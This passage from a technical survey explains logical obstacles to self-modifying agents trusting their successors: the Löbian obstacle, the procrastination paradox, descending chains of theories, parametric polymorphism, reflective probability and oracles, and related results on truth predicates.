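Now suppose that action a installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, a fallback fb′ and a theory T′. The successor will make an observation o′ and respond with an action new(o′). Write EU′ for expected utility at that point. To reach the target theorem, T has to prove three things:

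1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, new(o′)) over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities. (The full model adds a term for the chance that something outside interferes with the agent's program.)
2. If the successor always used its own fallback, this average would be at least EU(o, fb(o)).
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, new(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)).

Lines 1 and 2 are facts about the environment. Line 3 follows from the successor's design. Either the successor takes its fallback action, and the two sides are equal, or it has found a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. To complete this argument, T must be able to step from "T′ proves the inequality" to the inequality itself. It needs the principle

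∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)),

where □ means provability in T′, φ is the inequality, and n encodes an observation and an action. In words, what the successor proves is true. When T proves this principle for a formula φ, we can say that T trusts T′ for φ.

The agent would not need to trust its successor if it worked out in advance what the successor would do, but then the successor could hardly be more capable than the agent. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls an agent Vingean if it can choose an action without fully planning its later ones. An agent that uses backward induction is not Vingean, because it settles every later choice before the first one.

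### The Löbian obstacle

The natural choice is T′ = T, so that the agent keeps its theory when it rewrites itself. Gödel's method for self-reference lets us define a theory that extends ZFC and trusts itself for every formula. But by Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts itself for a formula φ proves φ(n) for every n. When φ is 0=1 this is a contradiction, so full self-trust makes the theory inconsistent. Trust for the utility inequality alone is also a problem, because T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

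If instead T and T′ are both ZFC, the principle is missing and the argument for line 3 fails. The agent then cannot use that argument to approve a successor that differs from the agent only in some harmless detail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle prevents a Gödel machine from showing that a new machine with the same theory is reliable. It also causes trouble for the fallback, which is to continue as the same machine. To prove that another action is strictly better, the machine must show that continuing would not turn out best. But if its theory were inconsistent, its later self might accept a proof for any policy, and by luck that could be the best one. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its theory consistent.

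### The button

Fallenstein and Soares also give an example that does not depend on the details of proofs. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it may as well wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky described this in 2013 as the procrastination paradox.

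In the model, action 1 is pressing, action 0 is waiting, and the fallback is to press. There is only one possible observation, so we can omit it. Pressing has utility 1. Waiting returns the agent to the same position, so EU(0) equals the expected utility of whatever the agent does there. If T trusts itself, line 3 states that this expected utility is at least EU(1). So T proves EU(0) ≥ EU(1), the target theorem for waiting, and the agent waits forever.

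A theory that trusts itself this fully is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including both that someone presses the button and that nobody does. An agent that uses ZFC has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares remark that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The example adds something to Löb's theorem because a repair that restores trust may bring the paradox back, even without a contradiction.

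### A consistent chain that never presses

Suppose the agent at step n uses a theory Tₙ that trusts Tₙ₊₁ for every formula, and no theory trusts itself. It may look circular to define each theory by reference to the next, but Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits such a definition. If Tₙ is simply PA plus trust in Tₙ₊₁, however, all the theories are inconsistent. Let F be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent":

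1. Suppose PA proves F.
2. Then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. But every Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so it also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, and F is true.
5. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem PA proves F.

Herreshoff avoided this with a guard. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof in ZFC of 0=1". The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

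ψ(n) → ∀x (□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Tₙ₊₁. For any particular n, PA can check that ψ(n) is true, so Tₙ does trust Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot establish line 3, and the argument stops.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Albert Visser with a chain of the same kind and proves that it is consistent. The proof also works for Herreshoff's chain. It begins inside ZFC, with the supposition that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number for which ψ(n) fails. Then Tₙ adds nothing to PA, the theory before it adds only trust in PA, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these theories are true, so T₀ is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC would prove this too,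 and so would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent. The later theories are also consistent, because each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, PA would prove that it was, and Tₙ would be inconsistent too.

Give these theories to agents with a button. Agent n waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that some later agent presses, and otherwise it presses. Each search has a generous limit on proof length, given by an explicit formula, so every agent reaches a decision. Let Gₙ be the Σ1 sentence "some agent from n onwards presses". Then Tₙ proves Gₙ₊₁ as follows:

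1. Agent n + 1 either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, Gₙ₊₁ is true.
3. If it waits, it has found a proof of Gₙ₊₂ in Tₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Gₙ₊₂ is true, and therefore so is Gₙ₊₁.

This proof is short enough for agent n to find, so agent n waits. The same holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button.

T₀ thus proves "for some n, agent n presses". For each standard n, it also proves that agent n does not press, because one can run that agent's program and write out the calculation. With P(n) as "agent n presses", T₀ meets the definition of ω-inconsistency. As with the pump controller that never shuts down, no observation at any step refutes the theorem that some agent presses.

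PA proves that agent n waits whenever ψ(n) holds, since lines 1 to 3 of the argument apply to every such n. So an agent can press only if its number codes a contradiction in ZFC. T₀ proves that some agent presses, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent. In every model of T₀, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number. Like PA + ¬Con(PA), T₀ has a false Σ1 theorem, but this one comes from the trust axioms and was not added deliberately. T₁ proves G₂, and G₂ is false, so the axiom "if T₁ proves G₂, then G₂" is false too.

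### A list that runs out

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axiom

∀x (□ₙφ(x) → φ(x))

for every formula φ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and the same argument cannot justify an eighth. To show these theories consistent, Fallenstein and Soares assume slightly more than ZFC, namely that a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large kind of infinite set) exists. Agents on such a list cannot put off the button forever, because the last one has no successor to rely on.

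Starting higher up does not help, even if the theories are indexed by infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Successors can also prove less mathematics. If the list starts with PA instead of ZFC, T₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, because it proves that PA proves this for each starting number separately, and it assumes that what PA proves is true. The last agent on the list uses PA alone and cannot prove the general statement.

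### Trust for Π1 claims only

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an endless sequence of true theories. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps Herreshoff's guard but replaces full trust with a consistency claim:

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

The consistency proof for Herreshoff's chain also works here, almost word for word. If ZFC had a contradiction, the theories before the contradiction would be PA, PA + Con(PA), PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on, and ZFC proves all of these consistent. Here the new axioms are also true, because every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each theory proves that the next theory's Π1 theorems are true, since a consistent theory containing PA has no false Π1 theorems.

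An agent can use such a chain for a goal like not destroying the world, as long as a program could check whether the world still exists at time t. The sentence "if I do this, the world is never destroyed" is then Π1, so predecessors can approve successors indefinitely. The button argument fails at line 3, because "some later agent presses" is Σ1 and the chain doesn't justify trusting successors about Σ1 sentences. The drawback is that no agent can trust its successors to achieve a goal of the form "this happens eventually".

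Each theory in the chain is slightly weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. Fallenstein points out that the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, never increases along the chain. But ordinals cannot decrease forever, so it eventually stays constant. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

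### Discounting as a guard

Agents usually compare total rewards over an unlimited future, and such a comparison does not look like a Π1 claim. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to rewrite it as one if the agent discounts later rewards. Let u(t) be the reward at step t if the agent takes the proposed action, and v(t) the reward if it takes the fallback action, both between 0 and 1. Let γ(t) be discount factors with a finite sum. The target theorem is now

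Σ γ(t)u(t) ≥ Σ γ(t)v(t),

with both sums running over all t. This is equivalent to the statement that for all M and N,

Σ_{t≤M} γ(t)u(t) + Σ_{t>M} γ(t) ≥ Σ_{t≤N} γ(t)v(t).

The left side assumes that the proposed action earns the maximum reward at every step after M, and the right side assumes that the fallback earns zero after N. If the action is worse overall, the left side will be smaller than the right for some finite M and N. If programs can compute the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors as exact fractions, each case is a finite calculation. The statement is then Π1, and Fallenstein's chain provides the necessary trust.

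For example, let γ(t) = 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, and let the agent receive 1 at every step from the moment someone presses the button. Pressing now gives a total of 1, while waiting gives at most 1/2. The target theorem for waiting is a false Π1 sentence, so no consistent theory containing PA proves it, and the agent presses.

Other reward schemes may make a short delay worthwhile, but none can make endless delay look harmless. If never pressing is worth 0, then pressing after step M is worth at most the sum of the discount factors after M, which shrinks towards 0 as M grows. This works only because the agent now cares when it presses. Any such discounting also makes the far future count for almost nothing, so a civilisation that survives for an enormous but finite time is nearly as good as one that never ends. Not everyone would accept this as a description of what they want.

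### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also devised a scheme, called parametric polymorphism, in which every agent keeps the same theory. Add to PA a name κ for an unspecified whole number, and for every formula φ the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ−1)),

where □ means provability in this same theory. A proof of a claim about κ thus guarantees the claim only for κ − 1.

The standard numbers satisfy the axioms when κ is 0, because then the condition κ > 0 is false. Suppose they satisfy the axioms when κ is n. Then every theorem φ(x, κ) is true when κ is n, so φ(x, κ−1) is true when κ is n + 1, and the axioms hold for n + 1. By induction, the axioms hold when κ is any standard number. Every theorem that does not mention κ is therefore true, so the theory proves no false halting claims.

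Suppose an agent at step t may act only if the theory proves that the next κ steps, starting with t, are safe. The agent has checked step t directly and wants to hand the remaining steps to an exact copy of itself. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the copy will either take a default action that is known to be safe or act on a proof that κ steps starting with t + 1 are safe. In the second case, the axiom implies that the κ − 1 steps starting with t + 1 are safe, and adding step t brings the total to κ. So the agent can approve the copy, and the copy can later do the same. Since the axioms hold for every standard value of κ, the agents are safe for any number of steps.

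For the button, the goal becomes "someone presses no later than step t + κ". When κ is 0, this means pressing now. The theory does not rule out κ = 0, so the agent cannot prove that waiting will meet the goal, and it presses. A safety goal, by contrast, is trivially true when κ is 0.

The scheme requires goals that can be divided into time steps. The agent also ignores what happens after κ steps, and it is hard to say what κ should mean to the agent.

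### Which endless chains can exist

Logicians had studied infinite chains of theories for reasons unrelated to AI agents. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that a program can list an infinite chain of true theories, each of which proves the next consistent. They also showed that PA cannot prove this about the whole chain at once, so some device like the guard ψ is necessary.

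Stronger kinds of trust behave differently. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states two theorems by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, one for Σ1-soundness and one for Σ2-soundness. A Σ2 sentence has the form "for some n, for every m, a checkable fact holds", such as "after some point, no fault occurs". A theory is Σ2-sound if all its Σ2 theorems are true.

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list an endless chain of theories that all have the property? |
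|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| It is Σ1-sound | Yes |
| It is Σ2-sound | No |

The button example gives a short proof of the last row. If we remove the limit on the agents' searches, agent k presses only if Tₖ has no proof of Gₖ₊₁ of any length. Deciding what an agent does may then require an oracle, but the sentences Gₙ still make sense and are now Σ2. If each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound, lines 1 to 3 still hold. Every agent then has a proof and waits, so each Tₙ proves a false Σ2 sentence and is not Σ2-sound.

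The middle row is compatible with the earlier agents, whose searches had limits and whose Gₙ was only Σ1. Suppose those agents use a chain of Σ1-sound theories. If agent n waits, it has proved Gₙ₊₁, which is therefore true, so a later agent presses. That agent presses because its search reached its limit without finding a proof. So in such a chain, the proofs that identify the next theory and show it is Σ1-sound must repeatedly exceed any limit of the kind the agents use. Each theory can prove that the next is Σ1-sound, but an agent with a fixed schedule of search limits will sometimes fail to find the proof it needs to approve its successor.

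In Visser's chain, each theory proves, for every formula, that the formula holds if the next theory proves it. The impossibility result does not apply to this chain because its theories are consistent but not Σ1-sound. Łełyk and Walsh found that endless chains of Σ2-sound theories also exist if the sequence of theories need not be computable, but then no agent could compute which theory comes next.

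That solution is unavailable when trust extends to statements about all properties of numbers, such as "this order is well-founded". Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved that among theories that are right about such statements, there is no endless chain at all in which each theory trusts the next in this way. One can therefore give each of these theories an ordinal rank higher than that of any it trusts. An agent that needs this much trust is again limited to a list of theories that eventually runs out.

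### Is there only a missing base case?

Critics have objected that the button argument is just a faulty induction. It shows that waiting at step n is fine if the button is pressed at step n + 1 or later, but not that any agent ever presses it. If there is a deadline, or if each successor has a lower rank in some well-founded order, some agent has to press the button. The critics also doubt that a real machine, with finite time and memory, could pass the job on forever.

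The diagnosis is right, but supplying a base case has drawbacks. A well-founded order allows only finitely many successors in a row, as with the list that begins at T₇. An agent with a deadline could work backwards from the last step, where pressing is unavoidable, but it would have to predict each successor's choice. A proof in the agent's theory that an order is well-founded is also not enough, since PA + ¬Con(PA) can prove that an order is well-founded when it isn't.

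Those who think the problem matters add that a person sees immediately that somebody has to press the button. They argue that a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete, and that the same omission might matter in cases where nobody notices it. One reader, commenting on *Vingean Reflection*, wanted each decision to have been checked by some particular version of the agent, and thought parametric polymorphism was on the right track. Of the repairs above, parametric polymorphism is the only one that has a base case and still lets an agent approve exact copies of itself indefinitely.

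### Copies, notebooks and later tiling results

By the time of the workshop, Fallenstein's chain and parametric polymorphism had dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the button, so *Vingean Reflection* proposed harder tests. In one, an agent with a strict safety rule examines its own code and may want to shut itself down because it cannot prove that it will stay safe. Parametric polymorphism passes this test. Agents on an endless chain avoid shutting down by creating a successor with the next theory, but they would want to do so every time they examined their own code.

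In another test, an agent facing a hard decision sees a copy of itself, in the same position, work through the problem alone and choose action a. The agent knows its copy acts only on proofs of safety, but still cannot conclude that a is safe. Parametric polymorphism doesn't help, because the copy's proof guarantees only κ − 1 safe steps and the agent needs κ.

Similarly, an agent that reads a theorem φ in its own old notebook learns only □φ. Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should act on φ if it has proved φ, □φ, □□φ or the same formula with more boxes. This solves the notebook problem if the theory is Σ1-sound, because such a theory proves φ whenever it proves □φ, so the boxes can be removed one at a time. An agent that used PA + ¬Con(PA), which is not Σ1-sound, would act on any φ, since that theory proves □φ for every φ. The rule does not help with the copy, because the agent cannot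 tell how many boxes the copy's proof had.

If we express "some number of boxes" as a single sentence S, for which PA proves S ↔ (φ ∨ □S), then PA also proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, whether or not φ is true. An agent that accepted S as evidence of safety would approve every action.

Later work mostly moved from proofs to probabilities, but Christiano's probabilistic system has its own procrastination paradox. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, MIRI researchers then developed reflective oracles, which let agents form hypotheses about themselves and similar agents. These oracles assume a kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. Demski considers this infeasible in our universe, so results that depend on it do not show how a limited agent can trust a more capable one.

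In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a tiling theorem for UDT agents, which choose a whole policy in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* states it as follows. For every self-modifying action m available after an observation o,

E(u | the agent does m) ≤ max E(u | the agent does a),

where u is utility and the maximum is over the actions a that leave the agent unchanged. One assumption is that a self-modification is worth exactly as much as its plain counterpart now plus the later action it would force. If the agent also expects its unmodified future self to choose the best later action, forcing that choice gains nothing. The theorem allows indifference, so the agent might still modify itself when nothing is at stake.

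The proof assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs. This removes the difficulty Fallenstein and Soares began with, because an omniscient agent never has to rely on a proof that only its successor has found. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with learning over many rounds, and shows that under further conditions the average advantage of self-modification shrinks to zero. Some versions require the agent's choices in different situations to be independent, and another requires the agent to explore. Even then, the agent could make a large mistake in any one round, and a single bad rewrite may be irreversible. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes a continuing project on when one logical inductor, representing human progress, should trust another that represents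 progress in AI.

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* brings proofs back into the discussion. It suggests organising self-improving systems so that they accept only changes to themselves that carry proofs. If the proof checker and its theory stay fixed, each change needs only a proof of the property in question, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The obstacle does arise when a change hands future approvals to a new checker and the system must prove, in a theory no stronger than the new checker's, that whatever the new checker accepts will be safe.

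## Agents that assign probabilities to their own beliefs (2013 to 2015, and later truth theories)

An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same theory. In 2013 researchers at MIRI tried to avoid this by letting the agent use probabilities. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) presents the idea, which came from Paul Christiano. An agent must assign a probability to any claim it can neither prove nor disprove. Its theory might be able to describe those probabilities almost exactly, even though no theory can describe its own truths. The agent might then trust its own judgement and that of a successor that reasons the same way.

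Alfred Tarski proved that a theory containing PA is inconsistent if it has a predicate True and proves True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ in its language. Gödel's method gives a liar sentence L for which the theory also proves L ↔ ¬True(L), and together these imply L ↔ ¬L. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz drafted a paper on a probabilistic alternative, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced in March 2013 as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

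### Strict inequalities

Let ℙ be a function that gives every sentence a probability, and let T be the agent's theory. ℙ is coherent if there is a way of picking a model at random such that, for every sentence φ, ℙ(φ) is the chance that φ holds in the model. This means ℙ gives logically equivalent sentences the same value, gives tautologies 1 and contradictions 0, and satisfies ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ ∧ ψ) + ℙ(φ ∧ ¬ψ). We also require ℙ to give every theorem of T probability 1.

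Any coherent ℙ defines a procedure for generating a random complete theory, meaning one that settles every sentence. The procedure goes through all sentences in a fixed order. Whenever the earlier choices leave a sentence open, it adds either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that ℙ gives conditional on those choices. The resulting theory contains φ with probability ℙ(φ).

Now add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention the agent's probabilities. ℙ is the actual function, and P is the agent's name for it. Christiano and his co-authors require that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

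if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

An agent with such a ℙ knows each of its own probabilities to any desired precision. But it may not know them exactly, and this is what avoids the paradox. Take a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ P(G) < 1.

If ℙ(G) were below some rational b < 1, the principle would make P(G) < b certain. G would then be certain, contradicting ℙ(G) < b. So ℙ(G) = 1. If the principle also held with ≤ in place of <, we could set a = b = 1 and conclude that P(G) = 1 is certain, which would make G certainly false. With strict inequalities, we can conclude only that P(G) is certainly above 0.9, 0.99, and so on.

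Yudkowsky's example is the sentence H, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If ℙ(H) were below 0.3, H would be certainly true, and if it were above 0.3, H would be certainly false. So ℙ(H) is 0.3. The agent is certain that its probability for H lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It assigns a 30% chance that this probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is exactly 0.3 or slightly over.

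Beliefs of this kind can arise outside logic. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) describes Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will be promoted if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2.

### Why a consistent assignment exists

For H alone, a graph is enough. Suppose someone proposes x as the probability of H, and we use the reflection principle to work out a revised probability. If x is below 0.3, the revised probability is 1. If x is above 0.3, it is 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the principle makes it certain only that the probability of H lies in each open interval around 0.3. This leaves H undecided, so the revised probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph of revised against proposed values therefore stays at 1 up to 0.3, drops vertically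 to 0 there, and stays at 0 afterward. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the two values agree. If the principle used ≤ instead, the revised probability at 0.3 would have to be 0, and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

To treat all sentences at once, Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to set-valued functions. For each coherent ℙ, let F(ℙ) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b whenever a < ℙ(φ) < b is true. This set is never empty, because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as ℙ in it. Any mixture of two members of F(ℙ) is also a member. If F also has a closed graph, meaning that the relation ℚ ∈ F(ℙ) is preserved under limits, the theorem gives a ℙ that belongs to F(ℙ), and such a ℙ is a reflective assignment.

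The strict inequalities ensure that F has a closed graph. Suppose ℙₙ converges to ℙ, and ℚₙ, a member of F(ℙₙ) for each n, converges to ℚ. If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then a < ℙₙ(φ) < b for all large n. So ℚₙ gives probability 1 to a < P(φ) < b for all large n, and therefore ℚ does too. With ≤ in place of <, this argument fails, because ℙₙ(φ) could approach b from above and exceed b for every n.

The proof does not show how to compute ℙ. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013 and added that nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it.

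### Probability zero for the standard numbers

Benja Fallenstein later proved that such an agent must be wrong about the whole numbers in one respect. A complete theory is called standard here if it contains every true sentence of arithmetic and its statements about P fit some ordinary function from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1. By Fallenstein's theorem, if T is consistent and contains PA, every coherent, reflective ℙ gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories.

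The proof uses G and the random theory:

1. Since ℙ(G) = 1, the random theory contains P(G) < 1 with probability 1.
2. By the reflection principle, for each n = 1, 2, 3, ..., it contains P(G) > 1 − 1/n with probability 1.
3. The chance that any one of these sentences is missing is 0, and 0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0. So with probability 1, the random theory contains all of them.
4. No standard theory contains all of them, because no real number is below 1 and above every 1 − 1/n.

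In a model of the random theory, 1 − P(G) is a positive infinitesimal, meaning that it is smaller than 1/n for every standard positive integer n. Its reciprocal is larger than every standard number, so the model contains nonstandard numbers.

The random theory is also ω-inconsistent. Let D(n) be the sentence P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n. The theory contains "for some n, D(n)", which follows from P(G) < 1, but also the negations of D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on. ℙ assigns probability 1 to "for some n, D(n)" and 0 to "D(1) or D(2) or ... or D(n)" for every n. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) points out this failure in the construction by Christiano and his co-authors. ℙ violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "for some n, φ(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(1) or φ(2) or ... or φ(n)" as n grows.

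### What finite additivity saves

Line 3 uses countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. If we assume this only for finitely many events, the standard theories can have probability 1 after all.

Let T₀ be the set of sentences that all standard theories share, and take a coherent, reflective ℙ that gives T₀ probability 1. For each sentence φ, assign the measure ℙ(φ) to the set of standard theories that contain φ. If two sentences belong to exactly the same standard theories, T₀ proves them equivalent, so the measure is well defined. If no standard theory contains both sentences, T₀ proves that they are not both true, so the measures of their sets add. The reflection principle still holds because the probabilities are unchanged.

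But for every n, the set of standard theories that contain D(n) has measure 0, while the union of these sets has measure 1. This resembles a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, where some ticket is sure to win although each has probability 0. We also cannot pick a theory from this distribution by randomly choosing one sentence at a time, because that procedure yields a nonstandard theory with probability 1.

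The repair changes how we interpret the probabilities but not the value of any ℙ(φ), so an agent that acts on these values will behave exactly as before. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explained that the finitely additive probabilities of sentences already determine a countably additive measure once nonstandard theories are allowed.

### Believing that one is reflective

The reflection principle describes the agent from outside. To trust itself, the agent would also have to believe the principle. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent, gives T's theorems probability 1 and is reflective". No coherent, reflective ℙ gives R positive probability. The proof uses a sentence K for which T proves K ↔ P(K ∧ R) < P(R).

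1. Suppose K and R are both true. Then P(K ∧ R) < P(R). Since P is reflective, it gives this inequality, and therefore K, probability 1. So P(K ∧ R) = P(R), which is a contradiction.
2. T can carry out line 1, so ℙ(K ∧ R) = 0.
3. If ℙ(R) were positive, ℙ(K ∧ R) would be less than ℙ(R). By the reflection principle, ℙ(K) would then be 1.
4. But then ℙ(K ∧ R) would equal ℙ(R) and be positive, which contradicts line 2.

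MIRI researchers had considered giving the agent some initial confidence in R and strengthening its self-trust by repeatedly updating on R. This result rules that out, because the agent gives R probability 0 and so cannot update on it.

### The button again

The procrastination paradox also survives the move to probabilities. As before, an endless series of agents want someone to press a button and don't care when. Suppose agent n presses if it gives probability below 0.99 to "some later agent presses", and otherwise waits. Write A(n) for "agent n presses" and B(n) for "some agent from n onwards presses". Then A(n) is equivalent to P(B(n+1)) < 0.99. Suppose that ℙ(B(n)) is below 0.99 for some n:

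1. B(n+1) implies B(n), so ℙ(B(n+1)) is also below 0.99.
2. By the reflection principle, ℙ gives probability 1 to P(B(n+1)) < 0.99, which means that ℙ(A(n)) = 1.
3. A(n) implies B(n), so ℙ(B(n)) = 1, contrary to the supposition.

So ℙ(B(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every agent waits. If this probability is strictly above 0.99, the reflection principle also makes the agents certain, for each standard n, that agent n waits, even though they are at least 99% confident that some agent will press. In the models that account for this confidence, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number.

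The proof-based agent that used ZFC did press the button. The probabilistic agent has more self-knowledge, which is enough to bring back the paradox.

### Reflective oracles

MIRI researchers later adapted Christiano's logic to programs that make random choices. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if the program consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

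A program can query the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any probability other than 1/2 would lead to a contradiction. At exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time. Allowing random answers at the threshold avoids the contradiction, as the strict inequalities do in Christiano's logic.

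Let program Aₙ output 1 if agent n presses the button, and program Bₙ output 1 if Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁ does. The definition of Bₙ has no base case, so running Bₙ directly might never end. Instead, Bₙ uses the oracle to draw an output with the right probability. Agent n asks the oracle whether Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1, and presses if the answer is no. If the probability is below 1, the oracle has to answer no, so the agent presses. If it is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer.

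Every Bₙ must output 1 with probability 1. If some Bₙ did so with a lower probability, Bₙ₊₁ would too, so agent n would press. Bₙ would then output 1 with probability 1, which is a contradiction. But this does not restrict the agents. The oracle can make every Bₙ output 1 while no agent ever presses, because each Bₙ is still correct given Bₙ₊₁.

When nobody presses, two assignments satisfy the definition of the Bₙ, all 0 and all 1. The smaller solution, all 0, matches the meaning of "someone eventually presses", because Bₙ should be 1 only if some agent presses after finitely many steps. The oracle accepts the larger solution, all 1. The larger solution would be the right one for a safety claim such as "this step is safe, and so are all the later ones", which fails only if some particular step is unsafe.

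### McGee's theorem

Logicians who wanted a truth predicate had met the same limit decades earlier. Since Tarski's theorem rules out True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence, some settled for weaker principles. McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) considers theories that contain some basic arithmetic and satisfy four conditions:

- Whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves True(φ).
- If an implication and its first half are true, so is its second half.
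- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
- If every numerical instance of "for every n, φ(n)" is true, then so is the general statement.

McGee proved that every such theory is ω-inconsistent. Stern (2017) gives a short proof in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*. A sentence is called ω-true if it is true and every sentence formed by putting "it is true that" in front of it a finite number of times is also true. Let γ be a sentence for which the theory proves that γ holds exactly if γ is not ω-true.

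1. If γ is ω-true, then it is true that γ is ω-true. This follows from the fourth condition, since "it is true that ... γ" is true however often we repeat the phrase.
2. If γ is ω-true, then γ is true, and so it is true that γ is not ω-true.
3. By the third condition, lines 1 and 2 cannot both apply. So γ is not ω-true, and the theory proves γ.
4. By the first condition, the theory also proves that γ is true, that it is true that γ is true, and so on.

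Line 3 states that some number of repetitions gives a sentence that is not true, but line 4 rules this out for each standard number. In a model of the theory, the number must therefore be nonstandard, and the resulting "sentence" is too long for anyone to write out.

Stern shows that this result, too, comes from Löb's theorem. If we allow the ω-rule, which infers a general statement from all its instances, then "ω-true" satisfies the three derivability conditions that Löb's proof needs. Löb's theorem therefore applies to ω-truth as it does to provability. But the third condition lets the theory prove that 0=1 is not ω-true, and this yields a contradiction.

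### From truth to probability 1

McGee's argument also applies if "true" means "has probability 1". *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) compares two systems that both give every theorem probability 1. The stronger one has the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent and proves nothing false in ordinary mathematics, but it is ω-inconsistent. The axiom does not exclude nonstandard numbers, because in a nonstandard model the limit in the axiom is taken over those numbers too. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and reject the system.

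Their weaker system is only finitely additive, and all its theorems hold of the standard numbers. But it becomes inconsistent if we add even a modest principle of self-knowledge: if φ has probability 1, then it is certain that φ has probability 1. The sentence G states that G does not have probability 1. If G had probability 1, that would be certain, so G would be both certain and certainly false, which is impossible. The system therefore proves that G does not have probability 1. This is G itself, so the system must give G probability 1, a contradiction.

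The system also cannot include the principle that an agent's probability for φ, given that its probability for φ is a, must be a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had called this principle uncontroversial. Another version requires the agent to defer in the same way to its future probabilities. Cieśliński and colleagues show that an agent that follows this version and keeps its probabilities unchanged cannot be certain that it will keep them unchanged.

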